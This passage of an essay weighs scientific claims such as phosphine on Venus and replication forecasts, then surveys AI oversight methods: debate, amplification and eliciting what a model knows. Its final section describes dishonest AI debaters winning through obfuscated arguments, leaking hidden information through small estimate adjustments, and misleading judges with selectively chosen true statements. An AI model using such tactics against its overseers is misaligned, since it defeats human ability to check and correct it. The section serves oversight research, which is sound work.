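Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, trace part of this spread to three pitfalls and suggest how analysts could avoid them. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* used simulated brain scans, and even with fewer choices to make than in a real study, different procedures still led to different findings.

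In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) sampled 100 published studies from across those fields and had at least five people reanalyse one claim from each. The sampling addresses another objection critics could raise to earlier studies, that the organisers had picked questions on which analysts were bound to disagree. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34% of estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.2.

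All the reanalysts backed the original claim in 34 of the 100 cases. If each reanalysis had independently had a 74% chance of agreeing, all five would have agreed in only about 22 cases, so the disagreement was concentrated in certain claims. Reanalysts who rated themselves as more expert did not agree with the original more often. The results probably make the literature look slightly more reliable than it is, because the organisers left out papers whose results they could not reproduce by following the published method, and because the reanalysts could see the original paper.

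Agreement among analysts apparently only weakly predicts whether a finding will hold up in new data. The study belonged to SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the programme's various measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another.

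### Forecasting which findings will replicate

A replication repeats a study with new data, so its result can be used to score forecasters' predictions. In a prediction market, researchers trade contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.7 tokens is then a collective forecast of a 70% chance that the finding will replicate.

In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published replications of 21 social-science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, of which 13 succeeded. Counting a price above 0.5 as a prediction of success, the prediction market was right for 18 of the 21 (86%), but with so few studies its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 97%. In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled this project with three others, and accuracy across the 103 findings was 73%.

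Accuracy means little without a comparison, so the last column of this table shows how many forecasts would have been right if someone had given the same answer for every finding in a project, whichever answer turned out to be more common.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Same answer throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2008 papers | 40 | 15 | 28 (70%) | 25 (63%) |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) |
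| Many Labs 2, psychology | 24 | 11 | 18 (75%) | 13 (54%) |
| *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 13 | 18 (86%) | 13 (62%) |

The markets beat the constant answer in three of the four projects, even though the constant answer had the benefit of hindsight. In the fourth, economics, they did no better. The markets were also too optimistic, with an average price of 0.63 when about half the findings replicated.

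Work published in 2026 has similar findings. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) report that markets forecast a 70% replication rate for 28 classic psychology findings, and 57% replicated. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data. In the SCORE programme, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checked forecasts against 37 replications and found a median accuracy of 73% for markets and 68% for groups that discussed each claim. Zimmer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that experts correctly predicted about three-quarters of 132 replication outcomes. Automated forecasts have been less accurate so far, with a median accuracy of 63% in the second round of the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*.

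Experts can tell, better than chance, which findings in their own field are unlikely to replicate, but it is less clear how they do it. Gordon and colleagues found that the p-value of the original result also predicted whether it would replicate, so forecasters could do fairly well just by distrusting weak statistics. That would not have helped with BICEP2 or OPERA, whose statistics were very strong. Successful replication also does not guarantee that a finding is true, because repeating a flawed experiment can reproduce the same error, as OPERA's second run did.

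### Measured success and reputation

Injection and recovery is the best validated of these methods because it measures a success rate for each signal strength in the same data that the claim depends on. In tests, a single journal reviewer finds only a quarter to a third of the serious errors in a medical paper. Forecasters are right about three times in four, on questions where always giving the same answer would be right at least half the time. Each of these rates is established only for the setting where it was measured. For example, nobody has shown that people who are good at forecasting psychology experiments are also good at judging spectra.

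Other forms of vetting rest mostly on reputation. LIGO's detection committee has passed one full rehearsal. The disputes over phosphine and dimethyl sulfide have depended largely on reanalysis by rival teams, a method with some famous successes but no known error rate. The same is true of expert judgment about whether a list of alternative explanations is complete. That judgment would be hard to test because the organisers would have to plant an explanation that no expert had thought of. *The present and future of peer review* points out that researchers do not agree on what journal review as a whole is for, which makes it hard to say how often it succeeds.

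## Rules for weighing a claim when the truth is out of reach

A planted test works because somebody knows the answer, but usually nobody does. Philosophers, statisticians and committees of scientists have proposed rules for deciding how much to believe a claim in such cases. They wrote most of these rules for claims about alien life, where the hardest question is how to account for explanations that nobody has thought of.

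### The experimenter's regress

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, more than four decades before LIGO did. Two of his detectors, aluminium cylinders weighing over a tonne and about 1,000 km apart, had vibrated at the same moments more often than expected by chance. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists during the dispute and found they disagreed about which of these experiments were any good.

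In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins argued that physicists looking for gravitational waves were stuck in a circle. A good detector records strong waves if they reach the Earth and nothing if they don't. But physicists can only learn whether the waves reach the Earth by using a good detector. Collins called this the *experimenter's regress*. It doesn't arise when success is obvious, as when someone copies a powerful laser and its beam makes concrete smoke. Gravitational-wave detectors had no such test, and Collins concluded that the experiments alone could not have ended the dispute.

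The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied in 1994 that ordinary checks had ended the dispute. Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by sending electrical pulses of known energy into the cylinders, and their method of analysis picked up these pulses much better than Weber's did. They also tried Weber's method on their own data and still found no waves. Weber had made plain mistakes too. For example, he reported coincidences between his detector and another group's, but he had compared recordings made more than four hours apart because of a mix-up over time zones.

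Collins makes the stronger argument about the pulses, because calibration assumes that a pulse affects the cylinder much as a gravitational wave would, and Weber could question that. Franklin's argument is stronger on the time zones. No theory of gravitational waves predicts a match between recordings made four hours apart, so Weber's procedure had found a signal where it should have found none. LIGO's analysts now deliberately shift their data in time because any matches they then find should be false.

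Calibration breaks the circle when both sides accept a stand-in for what they are looking for. The dispute over which ALMA dishes to include in the Venus data looks like a small regress, because each side can defend the choice that gives the result it expects. Testing each choice on artificial spectral lines could help settle the dispute.

Nobody can calibrate a method for inferring life from the presence of a gas, because Earth is the only inhabited planet anyone has studied. Šekrst (2026), in *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology*, calls this the n = 1 problem. Collins's argument is strongest in this case.

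### The probability of life, given the evidence

Catling, Krissansen-Totton and colleagues (2017), in *Exoplanet Biosignatures*, propose reporting any claim of life as a probability. If $E$ is the evidence, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{life}\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid \text{life})\,P(\text{life})}{P(E\mid \text{life})\,P(\text{life})+P(E\mid \text{no life})\,P(\text{no life})}.$$

$P(\text{life})$ is the *prior*, the probability of life given the kind of planet and star, before anyone saw the evidence. The other two quantities are the probabilities of seeing the evidence if there is life and if there isn't.

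Suppose 1% of planets of a certain kind have life, and a certain gas appears on all of those and on 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 of these planets, 100 have both life and the gas, and 495 have the gas without life. An astronomer who finds the gas on one of them should put the probability of life there at 100 in 595, or about 17%.

Now suppose that a process nobody has thought of makes the gas on half of all lifeless planets. Then 4,950 lifeless planets have the gas, and the probability of life is 100 in 5,050, or about 2%. The astronomer has the same spectrum as before and would still report 17%, because the calculation can only include processes that somebody has proposed.

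Šekrst borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock. A rebutting objection is evidence that a claim is false, while an undercutting objection is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Most objections to claims of life are undercutting. The unknown process lowers the probability of life almost to its starting 1%, but no lower, because it is not evidence that the planet is lifeless.

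The prior matters as much as the evidence. In their example, Catling and colleagues start with a 50% prior probability of life. The evidence has an 80% chance of appearing if there is life and a 25% chance if there isn't, which raises the probability of life to 76%. With a prior of 1%, the same evidence gives only 3%. They chose 50% because two planets, Earth and Mars, now orbit where the Sun could keep surface water liquid, and one of them has life. They admit this is rough, and that scientists' estimates for an Earth-like planet range from almost 0 to almost 1. *Searching for Life, Mindful of Lyfe's Possibilities* criticizes researchers for often setting aside the question of the prior as beyond the scope of their study.

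Catling and colleagues point out that the prior stops mattering if lifeless planets almost never produce the evidence, but that condition is demanding. They call a planet "very likely inhabited" at a 90% probability of life, and reaching that from a prior of 1% would require the gas to appear on fewer than about one lifeless planet in 900.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

Estimating that fraction involves ruling out the known ways a lifeless planet could produce the evidence and judging how many ways remain unknown. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2023) say in *Confidence of Life Detection* that astrobiologists have not clearly separated these two tasks. If hardly anyone has looked for alternatives, ruling out the known ones provides little assurance.

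They give several examples of claims later challenged by an unconceived alternative. In 1957 the astronomer William Sinton interpreted absorption in light from Mars as a sign of plant life, which he called "extremely likely". The absorption came from deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in Earth's atmosphere. In 1996 a team argued that microbes best explained a combination of features in a Martian meteorite, ALH84001. Over the next 26 years, other researchers found ways to explain those features without life. In 2016 another team reported 3.7-billion-year-old fossils in Greenland after ruling out the non-biological causes it knew of. Within two years, critics proposed that deformation of the rock had created the shapes, though the discoverers still defend their claim.

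Phosphine may be another case. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, notes that researchers proposed it as a biosignature in 2020 because no non-biological process was known to make it on rocky planets. Between 2021 and 2024, other papers suggested three such processes.

In these examples, the inference from "no known alternative" to "probably life" has failed repeatedly. The writers chose them because an unknown explanation turned up, so they don't indicate how often that happens. Gillen, in *Ascertaining the Uncertainty in Astrobiology*, would build caution about this inference into the definition of a biosignature by requiring that researchers have "reasonably explored and ruled out" its potential non-biological causes. By that standard, whether a gas counts as a biosignature depends partly on how much work chemists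 have done on it.

When a probability in the formula is unknown, Vickers and colleagues think the responsible answer is often "We just don't know; we haven't done the research." Someone who enters 50% to express ignorance learns only about their own opinion. Entering a range is more honest, but the range may be too wide to be useful. In the worked case, if the chance of seeing the gas on a lifeless planet could be anything from 0% to 100%, the probability of life could be anything from 1% to 100%.

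Kipping calculated how much data it would take to overcome such ignorance. Imagine a perfect telescope that surveys $N$ planets for a sign of life. Life produces the sign on a fraction $f$ of them, and something else produces it with probability $c$, so a planet shows the sign with probability $1-(1-f)(1-c)$. Kipping first treated all values of $f$ and $c$ as equally likely. If every planet in the survey then shows the sign, the Bayes factor in favour of life is

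$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that NASA plans to build, might survey about 25 planets. Even if all 25 showed the sign, the Bayes factor would be only 3.9. It grows so slowly that reaching 10, Kipping's threshold for strong evidence, would take 12,366 planets. Two other ways of expressing ignorance raise that number to tens of trillions. Only 14 planets would be needed if astronomers could be sure that $c$ was no more than 0.9, but a limit of 0.999 would raise the number to 461. It is hard to see how anyone could justify one limit over the other.

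The numbers are huge because the model gives serious weight to the possibility that nearly every lifeless planet shows the sign. A little evidence about lifeless planets would make that much less plausible. If astronomers already had two comparable planets that were certainly lifeless and did not show the sign, the model's requirement would fall from 12,366 planets to 4. Such planets are hard to find because those too hot or cold for surface water have different chemistry, and some of them might have life anyway.

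Kipping's workaround does not require planets that are certainly lifeless. Astronomers would divide the surveyed planets into two groups, choosing them so that life should be more common in one but other causes of the sign are equally common in both. With 12 planets in each group, 40 of the 169 possible pairs of detection totals would be strong evidence for life, roughly those where one group has at least seven more detections than the other. But the result would look the same if lifeless planets in one group produced the sign more often. *Comparative biosignatures with systemic retrievals* (2025) also judges a planet by comparison, looking for a departure from what lifeless planets would show, and similarly depends on getting that baseline right.

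### Aiming for few false positives

Another response is to look for signs that lifeless planets rarely produce, even if most inhabited planets don't produce them either, as Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2025) argue in *Life on the Edge*. Suppose a sign appears on half of inhabited planets and on one lifeless planet in a thousand. With a prior of 1%, finding it would raise the probability of life to 83%. Finding the gas that appears on every inhabited planet and 5% of lifeless ones would raise it to only 17%.

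Arthur and colleagues give the extreme example of a radio signal that spells out the first 100 binary digits of π. Searching for it would miss almost all life, but nobody knows of a natural source for it. Oxygen is the opposite, since much complex life may need it but several lifeless processes can build it up. They accept missing inhabited planets because the first goal is a single convincing case, and because physics and chemistry limit what a lifeless planet can do, whereas nobody knows what alien life must do. They suggest looking for liquid water at the edges of the zone where a lifeless planet could keep it, since water there might mean life was regulating the temperature.

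This is sensible advice about where to look, but it doesn't answer the objection from Vickers and colleagues. A false-positive rate of one in a thousand covers only the processes that somebody has modelled. Arthur and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is very difficult to estimate, and they don't try to estimate it for phosphine on Venus. Their strategy also requires many planets to check, and they concede that very few are currently available for some signs.

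### Two frameworks for grading claims

In 2021 Jim Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and colleagues published the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale for telling the public how far a claim has progressed. Arthur and colleagues applied it to phosphine on Venus.

| Level | What researchers must show | Phosphine on Venus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A signal that life is known to produce | Passed |
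| 2 | The signal is not contamination | Passed, cautiously |
| 3 | Life could produce it in that environment | Passed |
| 4 | All known non-biological sources are implausible there | Arguably passed |
| 5 | A second, independent signal of life | Not passed |
| 6 | New observations rule out alternatives proposed since the announcement | Not reached |
| 7 | Follow-up observations find behaviour predicted for life there | Not reached |

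The grade for level 2 is generous because it relies on follow-up observations by Clements's group, which no outside team has confirmed. A stricter reader would stop there. So a claim can reach level 4 on a seven-level scale while astronomers still dispute whether the gas exists.

Vickers and colleagues find a deeper fault in level 4, which concerns only known sources. Passing it might justify near certainty after many teams have spent decades searching for sources, but it means almost nothing if the search has barely begun. The public would hear the same number in both cases.

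A workshop in July 2021 produced a different framework of five questions. Meadows, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Community Report From the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop*, ask whether the signal is authentic, whether researchers have identified it correctly, whether anything other than life could produce it, whether life would be likely to produce it in that environment, and whether independent evidence supports either explanation. The first two questions are about detection and the other three are about interpretation. Researchers need not answer them strictly in order, but the workshop participants wanted high certainty about detection before anyone made a major effort to interpret the signal. Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025) applied these questions in *K2-18b Does Not Meet the Standards of Evidence for Life* and reached the conclusion in their title.

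The third and fourth questions correspond to two probabilities in Bayes' theorem, the chance of seeing the evidence if there is no life and the chance of seeing it if there is. Here the workshop departed from Catling and colleagues, who treat life as the "hypothesis of last resort". Meadows and colleagues want researchers to test it in its own right. The theorem supports this approach, because if a gas appeared on 5% of lifeless planets and 5% of inhabited ones, finding it would be no evidence of life, however many alternatives researchers had eliminated.

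NASA asked for an outside opinion, and the National Academies' *Independent Review of the Community Report from the Biosignature Standards of Evidence* (2022) was unenthusiastic. The committee preferred the established practice of testing several hypotheses side by side and warned that a new body to verify claims could harm openness and fairness. Vickers and colleagues report that the committee also said answering the five questions in any order might simply be ordinary science. They add that the questions give no overall level of confidence, which the CoLD scale was meant to provide. A 2024 follow-up workshop brought scientists together with journalists and content creators, and its *Communicating Discoveries in the Search for Life in the Universe Workshop Report* (2025) covers how to explain uncertainty to the public.

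Vickers and colleagues would instead copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Catling and colleagues had already borrowed the IPCC's probability categories, but Vickers and colleagues want to use its confidence scale, which runs from low to very high and needs no probabilities. A committee would rate how robust the evidence is and how far experts agree, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence. Just after an announcement, experts have had no time to agree or disagree, so the committee would have to say it is too early to tell.

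This scheme accounts for unknown explanations only through cautious scientists who withhold their agreement. There may not be enough of them, and Vickers and colleagues worry that the scientific community could lean towards overconfidence. A committee that rated the detection of water on K2-18 b before Bézard's team objected would have found that the published analyses agreed.

### When agreement is evidence

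Agreement between different methods can be very strong evidence. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin compared more than a dozen estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The estimates came from phenomena as different as the jiggling of particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, and they roughly matched. If the methods had been faulty, or atoms did not exist, there would have been no reason to expect the estimates to match.

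The value of a second piece of evidence depends on how often it would accompany the first if the claim were false. For two signs of life,

$$P(E_1\text{ and }E_2\mid\text{no life})=P(E_1\mid\text{no life})\times P(E_2\mid E_1,\text{no life}).$$

Arthur and colleagues compare finding oxygen and ozone with finding oxygen and a large, complex polymer. Sunlight makes ozone from oxygen, so an astronomer who has found oxygen should expect ozone whether or not there is life. The polymer would come from a largely separate process, so finding it as well as oxygen would be much stronger evidence of life.

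In the worked case, the value of a second sign depends on how independent it is of the first. The first sign, present on every inhabited planet and 5% of lifeless ones, raised the probability of life from 1% to 17%. A second sign that is equally informative and fully independent raises it to 80%. If the second sign appears on 90% of the lifeless planets that have the first, the probability reaches only 18%.

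Even a rare shared cause greatly weakens the combined evidence. Suppose each sign still appears on 5% of lifeless planets, but on one lifeless planet in a hundred a single process produces both. The two signs then raise the probability of life to 47% instead of 80%. Adding more signs that this process also produces could never raise it above about 50%.

Methods can also be independent with respect to one fault but not another. The Keck Array's agreement with BICEP2 was evidence against a faulty telescope, but not against dust, which could mislead both telescopes. A judge therefore has to ask which mistake would mislead both methods before counting their agreement as evidence. This applies to telescopes, teams of analysts and AI reviewers trained on similar data. The judge can only ask about mistakes that somebody has thought of, and nobody yet suspected the loose fibre when OPERA's physicists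 repeated their measurement.

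## How debate and similar methods are meant to oversee a stronger AI

A judge has to understand two methods to work out which mistakes could mislead both, and an AI system can produce arguments faster than anyone can read them. AI safety researchers have therefore proposed using other AI systems, or copies of the same one, to help the judge. Their proposals differ, but all assume that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.

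### Why judging might be easier

A programmer may search for days for a bug in a large program, but once someone points to the faulty line and supplies an input that triggers the fault, confirming it takes minutes. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023), then at OpenAI, treats it as a general principle that checking work is easier than doing it. People can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and can choose between smartphones they could never build. Leike accepts that cryptography has exceptions, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, but expects the principle to hold for academic research. Otherwise, a researcher could hardly convince colleagues of a good idea they had not already had themselves.

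Researchers do convince each other, so the principle must hold for much of science, but it depends on the judge being able to confirm a flaw once somebody has named it. Snellen's team reported that the phosphine line on Venus depended on a 12th-order polynomial, and anyone with the public data could check by trying a lower order. But when physicists suggested that dust could explain the BICEP2 signal, nobody could confirm it until the Planck team measured the dust at another frequency. The principle is also doubtful for claims that a list of explanations is complete. To judge whether some unknown process could make phosphine on Venus, a reviewer would have to search for one, repeating the original team's work.

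Leike proposes extending the principle in levels. People train an AI assistant on tasks they can check, use it to help them judge harder tasks, train a second assistant on those, and so on. Leike acknowledges that the main difficulty is knowing when to trust an assistant whose work nobody can check directly. To measure whether an assistant helps, Leike recommends in the talk that researchers insert a subtle flaw into a good answer and count how often people find it with and without the assistant.

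### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to debate each other. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most useful true information. Because a system can win only if the other loses, training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

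In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems debate where someone should go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that decides the choice, not everything relevant to it. Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and leave it for experiments to test.

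Debate can make a claim checkable even when checking it directly would take too long. Suppose a system claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to 78,500, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one and asks the system to split that half again. After about 20 splits, the dispute is over whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to check about 20 sums and test one number, instead of testing a million.

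The judge must be able to settle that last, smallest disagreement, and must accept that a system loses the debate if one of its points is refuted, even if its other points sounded convincing. Evidence made up of many weak indications fits this format poorly. Irving and colleagues suggest that the systems state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. They admit, however, that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge. Simulations with random noise are even harder, because a dishonest system could choose the noise so that every step looked plausible and only the final result was extremely improbable.

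### Splitting a question into parts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which a person who can't answer a question breaks it into smaller ones, copies of an AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly. The improved system can handle harder sub-questions, so the person can take on a harder question in the next round. Unlike debate, this method has no opponent. One of the paper's examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, where data on how such designs turn out would take ten years to arrive. The person might ask about usefulness, cost and risks separately, then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption.

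Splitting a question into smaller ones works only if the person knows how to split it and weigh the answers, and if somebody answers the smallest questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The system learned from tens of thousands of examples of splitting, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved puzzles. But a program did the splitting instead of a person, and it always received the correct answers to the most basic questions, such as whether two points were directly connected. The experiments therefore didn't test whether people can split real scientific questions, or whether correct answers to the smallest ones would be available.

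### Asking what the model knows

Researchers can also try to elicit information that a model has already learned. A model that predicts spectra well might have learned to distinguish a gas's signal from an instrument error, even if nobody can label examples of each.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, illustrated the difficulty in 2021 with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the system's internal calculations may register the theft although the people see nothing wrong. Suppose developers use cases they can check to train the system to answer questions. A system would get a perfect score whether it reported what it had worked out or what a person watching the camera would believe. The two kinds of answer differ only when the camera fools the person, and the developers have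 no labels for those cases.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed searching a model's internal activity for a signal that, like truth, gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. The search needs no labels, but a signal that tracks what most astronomers believe also passes this test. Another approach, weak-to-strong supervision, trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels in the hope that it will learn the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes.

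With elicitation, the judge doesn't have to follow an argument but does need a reason to trust the method on questions where nobody can test it. Even a perfectly honest model's answers are limited by the information it has. For example, it might give a well-founded probability of 40% that Venus has phosphine.

### What the theorems establish

Irving and colleagues argued for debate with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who can quickly check a proposed solution can settle the problems in a class called NP. If two debaters with unlimited computing power argue perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class theorists believe is much larger than NP. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes.

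*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs a realistic rather than unlimited amount of computing power. In one protocol, an AI system writes out the full argument and a second system points to one alleged mistake. The judge examines only that step, so the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

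Another version allows for disagreement among the human raters. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, Alice might exclude a study and predict that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The number of judgments this protocol requires is constant but can be very large. As written, it would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even in a favourable case, where a shift in the raters' opinions changes the probability of the final answer by no more than the same amount. The constants were chosen to prove a theorem, so a practical version could presumably use far fewer ratings.

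*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the judge has to read around 20 bits for a question that depends on a million bits of data. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

The 2023 theorems treat human judgment as an *oracle*, a source that answers any basic question. The oracle can also include readings from cameras and other sensors. The theorems therefore apply to a question about Venus only if somebody can look up the reading that would settle the dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also require an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time, and they leave open what happens when the oracle answers some questions incorrectly.

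### Arguments too large to refute

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to win. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both systems can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of those claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and neither system can do that. Bob knows that the argument has a flaw but cannot point to it. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. In this example Bob could show the judge the quick test, but many questions have no such test.

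*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's sub-claims is true, and Alice must pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If Alice has hidden one false claim among 100 and neither system can tell which it is, Bob can give each claim a 99% probability of being true and still maintain that one is false. Bob then wins because Alice can't show that any of these estimates is far wrong.

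These rules also let Bob defeat a correct argument that depends on many uncertain claims all being true. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, in which small errors in the sub-claims can't change the conclusion much. Stability is difficult to define correctly, and this led to an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

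An example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much stability matters. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some conclusion, and says 66 of them do. If the overall claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be wrongly counted, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one by picking at random. If Alice says only 50 do, one wrongly counted paper could change the outcome, and Bob may have to check all 50. Their protocol lets Bob win by showing that an argument is this fragile. Li and colleagues proved that honesty is then the best strategy on every question, whereas the 2025 protocol guarantees this only on average. They also proved that no protocol that can only put questions to the judge can work with substantially fewer human judgments.

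Other work from 2026 uses a single AI system instead of two debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes how such a system can prove results that would still hold if a small share of the human answers were wrong. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) aims to make these proofs efficient enough for practical use by letting the judge rewind the exchange to an earlier point and continue from there.

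Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments in empirical science to be stable because scientists combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. That describes the evidence for a drug tested in dozens of trials. But a claim to have found a gas in one spectrum is more like a chain of inferences, which fails if any one of them is wrong.

### Checks that need no access to the model

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when a judge who can question only one model, and cannot inspect how it works, is justified in accepting its answer. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies, and the judge's own error rate must have a known limit. For example, a random test exposes a wrong matrix product at least half the time, so a wrong product passes five tests at most once in 32. But more checks also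 give the judge more chances to reject a correct claim by mistake. A judge who carries out each check correctly 98% of the time will complete all five without error only about 90% of the time.

Random checks help less when a false claim has only one flaw. In another of their examples, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and violates one, checking a requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the violation. The organiser would need 299 random checks for a 95% chance, so it would be quicker to check all 100 requirements in order.

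Zhang and colleagues leave the chance of exposure to be justified separately for each application. The JCMT-Venus team can estimate this chance for ripples by inserting artificial lines into the data, but nobody can estimate it for a question like "Could anything else cause this?", because the answer depends on explanations nobody has considered.

A debate can also reach the right verdict through accurate statements and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a system can often win with any of several arguments and can choose the one that also serves another purpose. In their model, a debater adjusts each estimate by too little to lose the debate, but over many rounds these adjustments convey more and more information about an unrelated question. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated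 via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes how selected true statements can lead a model to a conclusion that those statements do not support.

People can be misled this way too. In 2020 a debater could have told a judge that three analyses had each found water on K2-18 b at more than 3 sigma. This would have been true but would have left out that all three used the same eight transits. An opponent could point out the omission, but would gain from it only if it might change the verdict.

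### The phosphine claim as a debate

Suppose one AI system claims that the radio data show phosphine on Venus, and another disputes it. The facts in this example come from the real dispute over Venus. The two systems split the claim into four parts, all of which must be true for the claim to hold.

| Part of the claim | What the judge can recompute | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The spectrum has a dip at 266.94 GHz | The dip, from public data and scripts | The existing data |
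| The dip is not a baseline ripple | How often the same processing creates false lines | A second phosphine line at another frequency |
| The dip is not sulfur dioxide | The dip's position and width, and limits from other lines | For June 2017, a simultaneous measurement that nobody made |
| The model of the atmosphere is correct | The amount and height of the gas, given the model | A sample of the air |

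The judge could settle the first part by rerunning the scripts, as Snellen's team did. Debate would probably help most with the ripples. A debater could propose repeating their test on other ripples, and a judge who knew no radio astronomy could see the false lines appear. Debate would help less with the choice of ALMA dishes, where the judge would find reasonable arguments on both sides.

The judge could recompute the limit on sulfur dioxide for the ALMA observation. For the JCMT observation of June 2017, the best evidence would be a simultaneous measurement of the gas by the same telescope, but nobody made one and it is too late to do so now. The debaters could still argue over whether a measurement from about that time applied to the same layer of air.

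The judge could also rerun the atmosphere model. That would confirm that phosphine should not last long at the height where the narrow line seems to form, but it would not show which assumption about the air is wrong.

This argument is fragile because an error in any of its four parts defeats it. If the judge thought each part was 80% likely and independent of the others, the whole claim would be only 41% likely. A large fragile argument takes a lot of work to check, but this one is small. Even if each part split into four more, the judge would face only 16 questions, though nobody can yet answer some of them. The argument also needs a fifth part, that nothing else could have caused the dip, and no calculation on the existing data would establish that.

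### When the evidence is missing

If a debate comes down to a question nobody can answer, the protocols still require the judge to decide, so the judge has to guess. Training then rewards the systems for predicting that guess. The theorems don't prevent this, because in them the judge's answer is correct by definition.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the limit precise in a 2026 paper, with a proof that compares two possible worlds differing only in the fact that decides the answer. In each world, one debater is honest, and the dishonest one can say exactly what an honest debater would say in the other world. The transcripts are then identical, so a judge who never reads the deciding fact must give the same verdict in both worlds, and that verdict is wrong in one of them. In the proof, the fact is available but the judge doesn't read it. A fact that nobody has measured has the same effect.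 Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, where debating whether the coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the result.

Debate can help a judge assess more of the existing evidence, but it can't produce new evidence. Splitting a question into smaller ones has the same limit because the answers still depend on the same basic facts, and elicitation can't draw out more than a model could learn from existing data.

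Defenders of debate can reply that a good judge would not have to guess. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a system that admits ignorance, if it can show that its ignorance is justified. A debate about phosphine could then end with the verdict that present data can't settle the question. That would be useful, especially if the debaters also identified the next observation to make. Some evidence that seems to be missing may also exist but not have been used. Mogul's team reported signs of phosphine in data that a probe had collected 43 years earlier, and Bézard's team showed without any new observations that methane could explain the supposed detection of water on K2-18 b. An AI system that could search every archive and model every gas might get far more out of existing data.

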